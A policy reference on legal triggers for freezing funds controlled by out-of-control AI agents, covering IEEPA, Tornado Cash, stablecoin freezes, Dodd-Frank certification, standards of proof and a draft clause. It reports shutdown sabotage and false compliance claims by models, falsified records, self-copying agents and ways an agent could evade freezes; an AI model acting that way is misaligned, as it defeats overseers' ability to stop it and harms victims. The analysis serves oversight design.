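| Changed fact | Is the source of the threat abroad? | Does a foreign national have an interest in the money? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is foreign | Probably | Arguable, if the developer can claim what its software holds |
| The agent has copied itself to a foreign server | Arguable | Not unless the host has a claim on that money |
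| A foreigner, or a foreign shell company, holds the account for the agent | Not by itself | Yes, at least in form |
| The agent stole the money from a foreign company | Not by itself | Yes |

The third row is the most likely. Banks check their customers' identity, so an agent that wanted a bank account would probably need someone to open one in their own name. If that nominee were a Canadian student paid $500, the government could argue that a foreign national had an interest in every dollar in the account. It could not make this argument if the nominee were American, even though the nominee's citizenship has nothing to do with how dangerous the agent is.

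The Act does not require the foreign interest to belong to the wrongdoer, so the Treasury could satisfy the condition in the last row by pointing to a foreign victim's interest. A German company robbed by an AI agent might then have to ask the Treasury for a licence to recover its own money.

The location of the threat is easier to argue. If a model trained in Virginia copied itself to a rented server in Singapore, the government would say that a substantial part of the threat's source was now abroad, even though nobody in Singapore had decided anything. A court might doubt this, but American judges have been very reluctant to question a president's finding that a threat exists.

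None of these facts shows that anyone has lost control of an AI system. If "any interest" is read broadly enough to cover the student, it would also cover an American manufacturer whose bank account secures a loan from a foreign lender, and only the declared emergency would protect the manufacturer.

The Treasury usually blocks funds by naming a person or organisation on a public list. The listing blocks everything within US jurisdiction in which that party has an interest. The Treasury therefore does not have to examine each account, but it needs someone or something it can list. It tested the limits of this approach when it listed Tornado Cash, a piece of software.

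### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount in a pool and receives a password, then uses it to withdraw the same amount to a different wallet. With enough users in the pool, an outsider can't tell which withdrawal matches which deposit. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain (a public, shared record of transactions) that run automatically when someone uses them. In 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, the developers permanently gave up their ability to change the pool contracts, and since then nobody has been able to alter or remove them.

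The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) listed Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022, because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen cryptocurrency through it. The listing covered a website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. Three months later, OFAC replaced that listing with one covering 53 addresses and described Tornado Cash as an organisation run by the holders of a token that lets them vote on some matters. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software.

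Six users of Tornado Cash sued, including one who had donated to Ukraine through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. The users argued that Tornado Cash was not a foreign "national" or "person", that the unchangeable contracts were not "property", and that Tornado Cash had no "interest" in them. The trial court rejected all three arguments.

On November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on the second argument alone. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) reasoned that property ordinarily means something that can be owned. An owner can normally exclude other people, and nobody can exclude anyone from using these contracts. OFAC's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature", but the court found that a person could own everything listed in that definition.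 The trial court had compared the contracts to vending machines. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeal court replied that a vending machine has an owner.

The court also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the software. North Korean hackers could still withdraw their deposits, and the sanctions mainly constrained people who obey the law. An order forbidding a runaway AI agent to spend money would have the same weakness, so a freeze has to be addressed to somebody who holds the money and can comply.

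OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list on March 21, 2025. Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the Treasury attributed the decision to a review of "novel legal and policy issues". According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the Treasury also argued that delisting would make the lawsuit moot, and stressed that the Fifth Circuit had not decided whether Tornado Cash could be listed as an entity. The users objected that the Treasury was trying to escape a judgment. One of the developers, the Russian national Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, and applying IEEPA to him raised none of the difficulties that the software did. OFAC's delisting notice (2025) removed one of the grounds for listing him but kept his property blocked.

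It is therefore still an open question whether something that is neither a human being nor a company can be a "person" under sanctions law, and this is the question that matters most for AI agents. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that federal courts have treated organisations run by token holders as persons that can sue and be sued. It suggests that such an organisation could have an interest in property if it kept some control over its software. But these organisations consist of people who hold tokens and vote, whereas an AI agent has no members, so the government would need a different argument to add one to the sanctions list.

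### Unowned software and the money it holds

Cryptocurrency in an AI agent's wallet should count as property under the court's test in *Van Loon*, so sanctions should still be able to reach it. People commonly own such coins, so the coins are "capable of being owned" even while an agent holds the wallet's private key, which works like a password. The case concerned program code that nobody controls, whereas whoever has a wallet's key can move the coins or refuse to.

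It is harder to determine whose property the funds are. Stolen money usually belongs to the victim, but there may be no good answer for money that an AI agent has earned or raised.

Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech wrote a paper on the dangers of giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency. In one scenario, which Kharif described for Bloomberg, an agent launches a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or an internet trend, raises millions and uses the money to destabilise a government. In others, it offers a bounty for hacking a large company or sets up a smart contract to hire a killer. These cases are hypothetical, but they show that an agent could have a lot of money to spend without stealing any.

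The memecoin's buyers paid willingly, so they may have no claim to the money unless the agent deceived them. The developer could claim whatever its software earns, but if the developer is American, that claim would not create a foreign interest. If no one has a valid claim, the coins are property without an owner, and it is hard to see how a foreign national could have an interest in them. IEEPA is therefore hardest to apply when an agent is most independent of people, which is also when a government would most want to freeze its money.

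A legal trigger written for loss-of-control events could avoid the problem if it depended on who or what can move the money, rather than who owns it. Investigators could look for evidence of that in login records, stored keys and past transfers. Ownership would still matter when a court later decided who should get the money back.

### An emergency since 1979

About 40 IEEPA emergencies were in force at the start of 2024, and presidents have declared several more since. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979 in response to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. The number in force has risen steadily since the mid-1980s, and faster in the past two decades, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

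The trigger in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is worded so broadly that a president can describe almost any serious foreign problem as unusual and extraordinary, and the description is hard to disprove. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice and no vote in Congress. Even after an emergency ends, the Act lets the president keep some property blocked if he decides that claims involving the foreign country make it necessary. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey and Rennack, 2024) reports that some people doubt whether the Act's oversight provisions are strong enough for such sweeping powers.

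President Trump stretched the Act further in 2025, when he became the first president to impose tariffs under it. He based one set on emergencies over illegal drugs and another on an emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits, which fit poorly with the Act's requirement that a threat be unusual.

The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs six to three on February 20, 2026, but not for that reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the case depended on the meaning of the words "regulate . . . importation". The majority held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The ruling limits what a president may do in an emergency but not his discretion to declare one. After the ruling, Trump ended tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba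 but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

The Canadian judges, by contrast, examined whether there had been an emergency at all. They had a definition to apply, whereas IEEPA gives American judges little more than the words "unusual and extraordinary" to describe the threat. The lower American courts let the tariffs continue during the appeals, so importers paid some of them for about a year.

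The ruling does not weaken the power to freeze property under IEEPA. The majority said the verbs around "regulate" cover steps a president might take to sanction foreign actors. Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote that Congress had meant to delegate "the power to freeze and control foreign property transactions". The word "foreign" would still be a problem in a case about an American agent.

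Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to have clear permission from Congress before it uses an old law for something of extraordinary economic or political significance. An order to freeze every account that AI agents operate might raise that issue, though an order to freeze one agent's wallet hardly would. It is hard to predict how the Court would rule, because the other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary in the tariff case.

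### Who can stop which assets

A freeze works only if someone other than the agent can stop the money from moving.

| Where the money is | Who can stop it | How an agent might avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| A bank account | The bank | Send payments before the order arrives |
| Cryptocurrency held by an exchange for its customers | The exchange | Withdraw to its own wallet |
| Stablecoins in the agent's own wallet | Often the issuer | Swap them for another cryptocurrency |
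| Bitcoin or ether in the agent's own wallet | Nobody without the key | No need to |
| Cryptocurrency in an unchangeable smart contract | Nobody, unless the program allows it | No need to |

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, USDT and USDC, can each block a particular wallet from using their tokens. Under the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, companies can issue stablecoins in the United States only if they are able to carry out lawful freezing orders. So even if an AI agent has sole control of a wallet, a company may be able to block the tokens in it. The freeze would have to happen before the agent swapped them for tokens that no company can block, which it could do within minutes.

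No intermediary can freeze bitcoin or ether in a wallet whose key only the agent has, but an order can make the coins harder to spend. OFAC has included digital asset addresses in its listings since 2018, and exchanges that comply with sanctions refuse to deal with those addresses. An agent whose address was listed would have trouble turning its coins into dollars, but could still pay anyone willing to accept them directly.

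Identifying the right wallet is also difficult. Tools for tracing cryptocurrency often rely on probabilistic rules and don't cover every address or blockchain, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026). There is no uniform standard for recording the results, and some institutions save screenshots as evidence. A judge reviewing a freeze would need to know how likely the tracing was to be correct and whether a second tool gave the same result.

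Anyone can also send cryptocurrency to a wallet without its owner's consent. An agent, or a person trying to discredit a freeze, could send a few dollars to each of 10,000 strangers. An order covering every wallet that had received money from the agent would then include all of theirs. The Fifth Circuit raised a similar worry about people who received money through Tornado Cash without knowing it.

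IEEPA gives banks and exchanges a reason to freeze too much. It protects them from liability when they comply in good faith, but if they let a blocked payment through, they can face a civil penalty of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the payment's value, whichever is greater. A bank unsure whether an account belongs to a listed party will therefore usually block it, as Canadian banks had reason to do in 2022. A new freezing law could limit this protection to banks that follow an order naming specific accounts.

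### The Treasury's "hold law"

In March 2026, the same Treasury report recommended that Congress consider a "hold law" for digital assets. The law would give institutions a safe harbour from liability if they "temporarily and voluntarily" held assets involved in "suspected illegal activity" during a "short-duration investigation". The Treasury thinks the law would be particularly useful for stablecoins.

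A hold law would avoid IEEPA's main difficulties because it would need neither a declared emergency nor a foreign interest. It would also be quicker, because an exchange could pause a suspicious withdrawal without waiting for the government. The exchange could do so without knowing whether the thief was a person or an AI agent, which would probably be unclear to it in the first hours of the $200 million theft.

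But the trigger is very loose. The recommendation does not specify how strong the suspicion must be, and the crime could be anything from terrorism to a disputed sale. It also does not require an official or a judge to confirm the suspicion. "Short-duration" is undefined and could mean six hours or six weeks. By the reasoning of the earlier cost example, suspicion strong enough to justify a six-hour freeze would often be far too weak to justify a six-week one.

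The safe harbour would also shift losses from mistaken holds to customers. Without it, an exchange that wrongly holds a customer's money risks a lawsuit, which gives it some reason to check. The Treasury partly anticipates this objection by asking Congress to consider consumer protection and transparency about when an asset is frozen, but it leaves the details open. A sensible condition would be that an institution loses the protection if it doesn't promptly tell the customer about the hold and the reason for it.

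Because holds would be voluntary, an exchange could also refuse to cooperate. The law would not help when an agent spent money it had earned lawfully, since there might be no illegal activity to suspect.

Neither IEEPA, the hold-law proposal, nor any of the AI laws and bills discussed earlier makes an AI system's control of funds a ground for freezing them.

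## Who certifies an emergency, and on what evidence

Even with a well-worded trigger, someone has to decide whether the facts satisfy it, often overnight and on incomplete evidence. American law has a detailed procedure for a similar decision. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government take over and wind up a large financial firm, such as a broker or the parent company of a bank, before it collapses. The decision is urgent, the target is a private business, and a mistake is very hard to undo, so the procedure is a reasonable model for a freeze on AI-controlled funds.

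### Taking over a failing financial firm

The first steps are in the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section.

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, each recommend the takeover by a two-thirds vote. For brokers and insurers, a specialist regulator replaces the FDIC.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the President and makes seven findings. They include that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would have "serious adverse effects on financial stability", and that no private rescue is available.
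3. If the firm's directors object, the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal, and the firm can oppose the petition at a private hearing.
4. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the government wins automatically.

Danger of default is the most precise of these findings. The statute gives four tests for it, any one of which is enough. One is whether the firm is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its debts in the normal course of business, and an accountant with access to the books could largely check that. By contrast, the statute doesn't define "serious adverse effects on financial stability".

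The court can review only the Treasury Secretary's more precise findings, that the business is a financial company and that it is in danger of default. Under the U.S. Code's section on judicial review, the court decides whether those findings were "arbitrary and capricious," which is a lenient test. It cannot consider the threat to financial stability, although that threat is what justifies the emergency power. If the court rejects a finding, the Secretary can amend the petition and file it again. Once the court approves the takeover, no judge can suspend it during an appeal.

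The secrecy is justified because news of the petition could start a run on the firm. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison. A freeze also needs some secrecy, because an agent that learned of an application to the court could empty the account first. But that need ends once the bank has blocked the money, and the account holder should then hear about the freeze immediately.

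The 24-hour deadline is worth copying, but without the automatic approval, which lets a takeover go ahead if the judge needs another day to understand the evidence. A freeze could instead begin at once and lapse unless a judge confirmed it within 24 hours. If no court could sit in time, the lapse would release money to a dangerous agent, so the law would need a duty judge and perhaps a very short extension.

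Title II also requires the Secretary to send congressional leaders a summary of the evidence within 24 hours of the takeover, so officials have to write down their reasons while they still remember them.

### A weekend in March 2023

No administration had used Title II by March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Regulators instead used an exception for "systemic risk" that Congress created for banks in 1991, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers may lose part of any deposits above the insured $250,000. Setting that rule aside requires the same two-thirds votes by the Fed and the FDIC and a determination by the Secretary in consultation with the President, but no court takes part.

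California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, and New York's closed Signature on Sunday, March 12. The Secretary approved the exception for both banks that Sunday, after a process of about two days, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). GAO audits federal agencies for Congress and must review every use of the exception.

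Fed and FDIC staff gave six connected reasons, starting with withdrawals from other banks and ending with harm to the wider economy. They had good evidence of the withdrawals, because examiners collected current figures from banks over the weekend and several banks were already struggling to pay customers on March 10. For the effects on lending and the wider economy, staff relied more on economic theory and past crises. Treasury staff also used bank filings from December 31, which were ten weeks old.

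Both boards voted unanimously, but their votes and the Secretary's approval were not three separate checks of the facts. The Fed and the FDIC had gathered much of the evidence together. FDIC lawyers had also shown their supporting material to Treasury staff and others, and revised it, before the FDIC's board met.

Some of those involved also had a stake in the result. The Fed had been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor and the FDIC had been Signature's, so a wider panic would have reflected badly on both. Treasury staff consulted venture capital representatives, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits came from businesses that venture capital had financed. The decision may still have been right. A certifier has to listen to the people who know most about a crisis, even though they often helped to cause it or stand to lose from it.

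The FDIC estimates that protecting the uninsured deposits cost $16.7 billion, which it charged to 110 banks. Nearly two years later, GAO concluded that the decision to protect them had likely helped to prevent further instability, but it could not separate the effect from that of a Fed lending programme announced at the same time. A freeze on an agent's funds would raise the same difficulty, because if it works, nobody finds out what the agent would have done with the money. It is much easier to check later whether the agent had ignored a stop command.

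### Was "systemic risk" stretched?

The Dodd-Frank Act uses "systemic risk" 39 times and "financial stability" 108 times without defining either. In *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, Skinner (2025) argues that such vague terms have let regulators substitute their own judgment for Congress's.

Her strongest example is from 2008. Congress had written the bank exception for troubled banks, but regulators used it to guarantee new debt and business deposits across the industry, including at healthy banks and their parent companies. At their peaks, the guarantees covered about $350 billion of debt and $800 billion of deposits. Officials reasoned that once they had found systemic risk, the normal limits on FDIC assistance no longer applied. GAO concluded that Congress had not intended this and asked lawmakers to clarify the law.

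In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks in receivership, meaning failed banks that the FDIC has taken over. It also wrote a separate procedure for guaranteeing bank debt in a "liquidity event", which it defined by market conditions, such as an "exceptional and broad reduction" in firms' ability to sell assets without an unusual discount. That procedure requires two-thirds votes by both boards and the Secretary's written consent.

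The rescue of March 2023 revived the complaint. Marketplace (2023) reported that some economists doubted whether Silicon Valley Bank's failure threatened the system. *US regulators are setting a dangerous precedent on Silicon Valley Bank*, from the Center for Financial Stability, describes a *Financial Times* article in which Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC in 2008, objected to the rescue. Yet Skinner quotes Bair calling the 2008 guarantees "a good model", although they had much less support in the statute than the 2023 rescue did. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the rescue may have prevented a wider run, but warns that officials with broad powers can have "itchy trigger fingers".

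The wording of the law gives critics a much weaker case against the 2023 decision than against the 2008 guarantees. Both banks had failed and were in receivership, and the FDIC's guarantee covered only their depositors, so the dispute was mainly over a forecast. Skinner replies that the Fed's lending programme gave other banks much the same protection, so together the two measures backed every deposit in the country. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but the Fed was using a different power.

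The receivership requirement seems to have limited the power better than requiring several approvals did. In 2008, two boards and the Secretary all accepted the stretched reading of the exception. After 2010, the exception applied only to banks in receivership, so officials could not use it to help healthy banks, however many of them agreed.

Skinner also gives an example of an agency loosening limits that existed only in its own guidance. In 2019, the council of regulators that identifies risky financial firms committed to weighing costs against benefits and set "severe damage" to the economy as its threshold. In 2023, although Congress had not changed the statute, the council's new leadership dropped the cost-benefit commitment and changed the threshold to an event that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy.

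### The scale of proof

The table gives the four usual standards of proof, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | Rough meaning | A freezing power that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts make the event a real possibility | Britain's account freezing orders, under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | The facts support a belief that it happened | Final orders under Britain's Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010, since repealed |
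| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | The EU's account preservation order comes closest: a creditor without a judgment must show that the claim is "likely to succeed" |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Much more likely than not | No well-known one; US courts require it before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |

The balance of probabilities is the only standard of proof with a definite figure, which is anything above 50%. Lawyers disagree about what probability the other standards require, and about how large the gap is between suspicion and belief.

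A British court can freeze an account for up to two years if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from crime or that someone intends to use it for crime. That standard is low for such a long freeze, but the owner can ask the court to lift the order or release money for living expenses. To take the money permanently, the authorities must prove their case on the balance of probabilities.

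The repealed terrorism law is a better model for an emergency. The Treasury could freeze a person's assets for up to 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but it needed reasonable belief to continue the freeze for a year. Parliament passed the law after the Supreme Court struck down an earlier order that had allowed freezes on suspicion alone. This approach lets officials act quickly on weak evidence but requires them to find stronger evidence within 30 days if they want to continue the freeze.

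Clear and convincing evidence is too high a standard for the first day. It would make more sense before a court permanently transfers money whose ownership is disputed.

### How much a positive test proves

An official can easily mistake a reliable test for strong proof. Suppose that monitoring software flags 100,000 cases of possible loss of control, of which 1 in 1,000 is real. An examiner's test then catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

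| | Real cases | False alarms | Chance that a case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Positive on one test | 95 | 999 | About 9% |
| Positive on a second, independent test | About 90 | About 10 | About 90% |

After one positive result, the probability that a case is real is only about 9%, because false alarms are much more common than real cases. A positive result is 95 times as likely in a real case as in a false alarm (95% divided by 1%), so each independent positive multiplies the odds that the case is real by 95. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 95 to 999 after one positive result. A second raises them to 9,025 to 999, which is a probability of about 90%.

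In the cost example at the start of this reference, a freeze of a few hours was worthwhile above a probability of about 2%, and a week-long freeze above one third. One positive result would therefore justify only the short freeze, but two independent positive results would also justify the week-long one.

The probability that a positive result indicates a real loss-of-control event depends heavily on what share of flagged cases are real. If 1 in 20 were real, a single positive result would raise the probability to about 83%. Nobody knows the true share, and it would vary with the source of the report. A case is much more likely to be real if an operator calls to say that an agent is ignoring commands than if an automated alert flags it.

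A model's capabilities are also relevant evidence. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures for when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. An evaluation showing that a model has crossed such a threshold doesn't show that it has escaped anyone's control, but it can make a later report of lost control more believable.

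### Two certifiers reading the same logs

The jump from 9% to 90% happens only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's. Two certifiers who read the same developer's logs will share some mistakes, however honest and skilled they are. If a server failed to record that an agent obeyed a stop command, both certifiers will conclude that the agent disobeyed.

Suppose that a tenth of the 999 false alarms come from log faults of this kind. The second certifier will repeat those 100 or so mistakes and wrongly confirm about 9 of the other false alarms, leaving about 109 false alarms alongside 90 real cases. The probability that a twice-confirmed case is real is then about 45%, which is too low to meet the balance of probabilities standard. If half the false alarms come from such faults, the probability is about 15%, and if all of them do, the second certifier adds almost nothing.

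Reviewers who share the same logs can also miss real cases. A second reviewer with METR's early, incomplete batch of OpenAI transcripts would have missed the falsified records too. Requiring votes from several bodies, as in March 2023, doesn't solve this problem if they all rely on the same evidence.

The second piece of evidence should therefore come from somebody other than the developer, and it has to help show whether the agent was acting against instructions. A bank's records can prove that a payment left an account at 3:12, but they don't show whether anyone had tried to stop the agent. If the operator had also told the bank to block the agent's login at 3:00, the bank would have its own evidence that the agent was acting against instructions.

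### Published indicators and thresholds

Governments have no agreed threshold for a certifier to apply. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. If a model's weights are public, there may be no developer monitoring it.

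The warning levels by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology are the most detailed attempt to fill this gap. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 includes cases where two or more of their seven indicators appear in the same system. Level 4 includes three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Counting indicators is simple but could mislead a certifier, because several overlap. If an agent lies about its progress to avoid being replaced, that one lie might count three times, as deception, scheming and self-preserving behaviour. Much of the scale also describes how common incidents are across many systems, whereas a freeze requires a finding about one system.

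The same paper gives a reason to doubt an agent's own account of what it did. In shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Palisade also documented models that claimed to have complied while describing actions meant to prevent the shutdown. A certifier should therefore check whether the process is still running and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

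*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applies them to ten real and constructed incidents. Three kinds of event lead to escalation without proof of harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, copying of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. Five of the ten incidents reached the highest category. The only incident classed under loss of control led to a lower-level alert, so strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent was not enough in that case to reach the highest category.

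Their argument for acting before harm applies well to a freeze. They would allow early action if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely otherwise, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. An agent with money often meets the last condition, because the developer sees the agent and the bank sees the payments. Their rules also group incidents with the same root cause, so an official could treat 30 thefts of $50 million as one event.

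Gomez and colleagues add that a threshold cannot work if it depends on data that nobody holds. When a loss of control involves money, most of the necessary data exists, but different organisations hold it.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands and what followed | Operator or developer | The command may never have reached the agent |
| The agent's actions and written reasoning | Whoever runs the model | The agent may have falsified or concealed them |
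| Copies running elsewhere | Cloud providers | A person may have started them |
| Payments | Bank, exchange or public blockchain | A person may have approved them |
| Signs of a break-in | The victim | A human attacker can leave the same traces |

The last three rows show why an official needs evidence about people as well as the agent. A payment at 3:12 is weak evidence of a loss of control until someone establishes that no employee made or approved it.

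It is also hard to prove that an emergency is over. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again when people relax containment. If officials had to prove that no copies remained before releasing the money, a freeze might never end. A fairer rule would let the freeze expire unless officials produce new evidence that the agent can still reach the account. They would sometimes release money too early, but they could freeze it again.

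### Developer, institute, evaluator, minister or judge

| | Speed | Access | Expertise | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Minutes, once it notices | Its own logs, rarely the bank's | High | Strong: liability, reputation and sales |
| Government AI institute | Hours, with staff on call | Good only with a legal right to the logs | Fairly high | Moderate: earlier safety assessments, pressure from ministers |
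| Independent evaluator | Days or weeks | Whatever the developer allows | High | Moderate: funding and future access |
| Minister | Hours | Through officials | Low | Strong: political |
| Judge | Hours, through a duty judge | Whatever the parties provide | Low | Very little |

A developer will often be the first to know that its agent is out of control, and it may be able to stop the agent without a freeze. But it has a reason to deny that it has lost control. It could also falsely certify that a customer's agent is out of control during a dispute over the bill. Developers should have to report a loss of control and hand over evidence, but someone else should decide whether it is an emergency.

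A government AI institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, seems the best choice to make the first decision, because its staff can read the logs and understand how agents fail. These institutes have mostly tested models by agreement with the companies, so in an emergency an institute would need a right to demand records. It would also need protection from interference by ministers, and a rule for cases where it had tested the model itself. An institute that had recently approved a model might be slow to certify that it was out of control. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, had similar reasons to worry about how the bank's failure looked.

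Independent evaluators have the expertise to certify an emergency, but they usually arrive too late, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face, and they depend on the developer for access. An evaluator could still give a second opinion before a court extended a freeze, especially if the court or the state chose and paid the evaluator.

The argument for having a minister certify an emergency is that an elected government should answer for drastic measures. That makes sense for closing a data centre or halting a payments network, where the official has to weigh harm to thousands of people. It is much less persuasive for freezing one agent's account, where the main questions are factual. A minister also has the most to gain from stretching the definition. H.R. 9917 increases that risk by letting the Secretary of Homeland Security both make the determination and hear the first appeal against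 it.

Judges know little about AI, but they regularly handle urgent freezes. An English judge can hear an application at night without the account holder present, in which case the applicant must disclose the facts and arguments against its own case. A judge can decide whether an operator sent a stop command and whether an agent moved money afterwards, but would be much less able to assess a forecast of catastrophe and would probably defer to whoever made it.

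The most promising combination would let an institute order a hold of a few hours on reasonable suspicion and require a judge to confirm any extension on a higher standard. The judge should also require at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the developer. In the invented example, requiring two positive tests instead of one cuts false alarms from 999 to about 10, but it also catches about 90 of the 100 real cases instead of 95, so about five more dangerous agents would get their money back.

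## A trigger for freezing AI-controlled funds, drafted and tested

No law or bill described so far freezes funds because an AI system controls them, so a drafter would have to assemble a trigger from laws written for other purposes. Two freezing powers are especially useful. Britain's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing etc. Act 2010* (2010), since repealed, let the Treasury freeze assets in two stages and required stronger evidence for the second. The CLARITY Act, a US bill on digital assets, would let crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers hold suspicious transactions, much as the US Treasury had recommended in March 2026. The House of Representatives passed a version by 294 votes to 134, but in August the Senate's version still needed 60 votes to advance, according to K&L Gates' *Digital Asset Update CLARITY Act Takes Another Step Forward* (2026).

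The table applies the six questions for any definition to all ten laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Which system or target? | What conduct? | What harm? | What link? | What exclusions? | Who decides, on what proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (reports) | Frontier models | Loss of control, among others | Death or injury, for loss of control | "Causing" | Some deception tests | Developer; none stated |
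| EU AI Act (reports) | AI systems | Any malfunction | Death or serious harm, among others | Direct or indirect | Research before release | Provider; reasonable likelihood of a link |
| H.R. 9917 (shutdowns) | AI systems that took over $100 million of computing | Pursuing an unintended goal, among others | None, for loss of control | None, for loss of control | Structured testing | Homeland Security Secretary; none stated |
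| NC12 (shutdowns) | AI systems that data centres use or deploy | A network compromise | Catastrophic risk | "Caused, or contributed to" | None | Secretary of State; reasonable grounds to believe |
| Canada's Emergencies Act (any measure) | Anyone | Threats of serious violence | Serious danger to lives or the country | Emergency arises from the threat | Situations other laws can handle | Cabinet; reasonable grounds to believe |
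| UK Civil Contingencies Act (any measure) | Anyone | Any event | Serious damage to welfare, environment or security | "May cause" | Situations existing law can handle | Ministers, who must be satisfied |
| IEEPA (freezes) | Property with a foreign interest | Any threat, largely from abroad | Danger to US security, foreign policy or economy | "Any interest" | Purely domestic cases | President; none stated |
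| Dodd-Frank, Title II (takeovers) | Financial firms | Default, or danger of it | Serious effects on financial stability | Harm follows from the firm's failure | Firms with a private rescuer | Two boards, the Treasury Secretary and a court; lenient review |
| UK asset-freezing Act of 2010 (freezes) | People and groups | Involvement in terrorism | None, but the freeze must be necessary | Involved, or controlled by or acting for someone who is | None | Treasury; suspicion for 30 days, belief for a year |
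| CLARITY Act (holds) | Wallets, accounts and transactions | A breach of any law | None | "Relates to" or "linked to" | None | Exchange or issuer on reasonable belief, or an agency on reasonable suspicion |

None of the legal texts identifies both an AI system and the money to freeze. The four AI laws and bills identify the system, and the freezing powers identify the money or its owner. Only H.R. 9917 comes close to a test of whether anyone can still stop the system, and it lists obstruction of a shutdown as only one of several grounds. Most of the others depend on harm or a forecast of harm, which an official can rarely establish in the first hours.

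They differ most on the standard of proof, and some don't state one. Even specialists then disagree about what the standard is, and an account holder would have even less idea of what he had to disprove. In *The “Specially-Designated Global Terrorist” Designation Scheme and its Constitutional Flaws*, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, says US terrorist listings under IEEPA lack an evidentiary standard. The Charity & Security Network, an advocacy group, says the government needs "reasonable suspicion" for a listing.

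### A draft clause

The clause below is a drafting exercise, not anyone's proposal, and its figures are illustrative. The "institute" is a government body with technical staff, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The "holder" is the bank, exchange or stablecoin issuer that can stop the money from moving.

1. An order may cover funds only if:
   - (a) an identified AI system can move them, either by itself or through someone acting on its instructions;
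   - (b) the system has taken, moved or tried to move assets without permission from anyone entitled to give it;
   - (c) those assets total at least $1 million, or the system has offered payment for violence or for breaking into a computer system; and
   - (d) no responsible person has shown that they can stop the system from moving the funds.
2. No order may rely on:
   - (a) transfers that a person is directing;
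   - (b) a software fault that a responsible person is correcting, for up to four hours after that person first answers the institute;
   - (c) automated trading or payments within limits that a responsible person has set; or
   - (d) conduct whose effects stay within the systems, accounts and money set aside for a test.
3. If the institute reasonably suspects that paragraph 1 applies and paragraph 2 does not, it may order the holder to block transfers from named accounts or wallets for up to 24 hours. It must at the same time demand that every responsible person it can find preserve their logs and show control within four hours. It may not order a second hold on substantially the same evidence.
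4. After those four hours, a judge may freeze the funds for up to seven days on finding it more likely than not that paragraph 1 applies and paragraph 2 does not, and that no narrower step would work. At least one piece of evidence must come from someone other than the developer or operator. The judge may renew the freeze on fresh evidence, up to 28 days in all.
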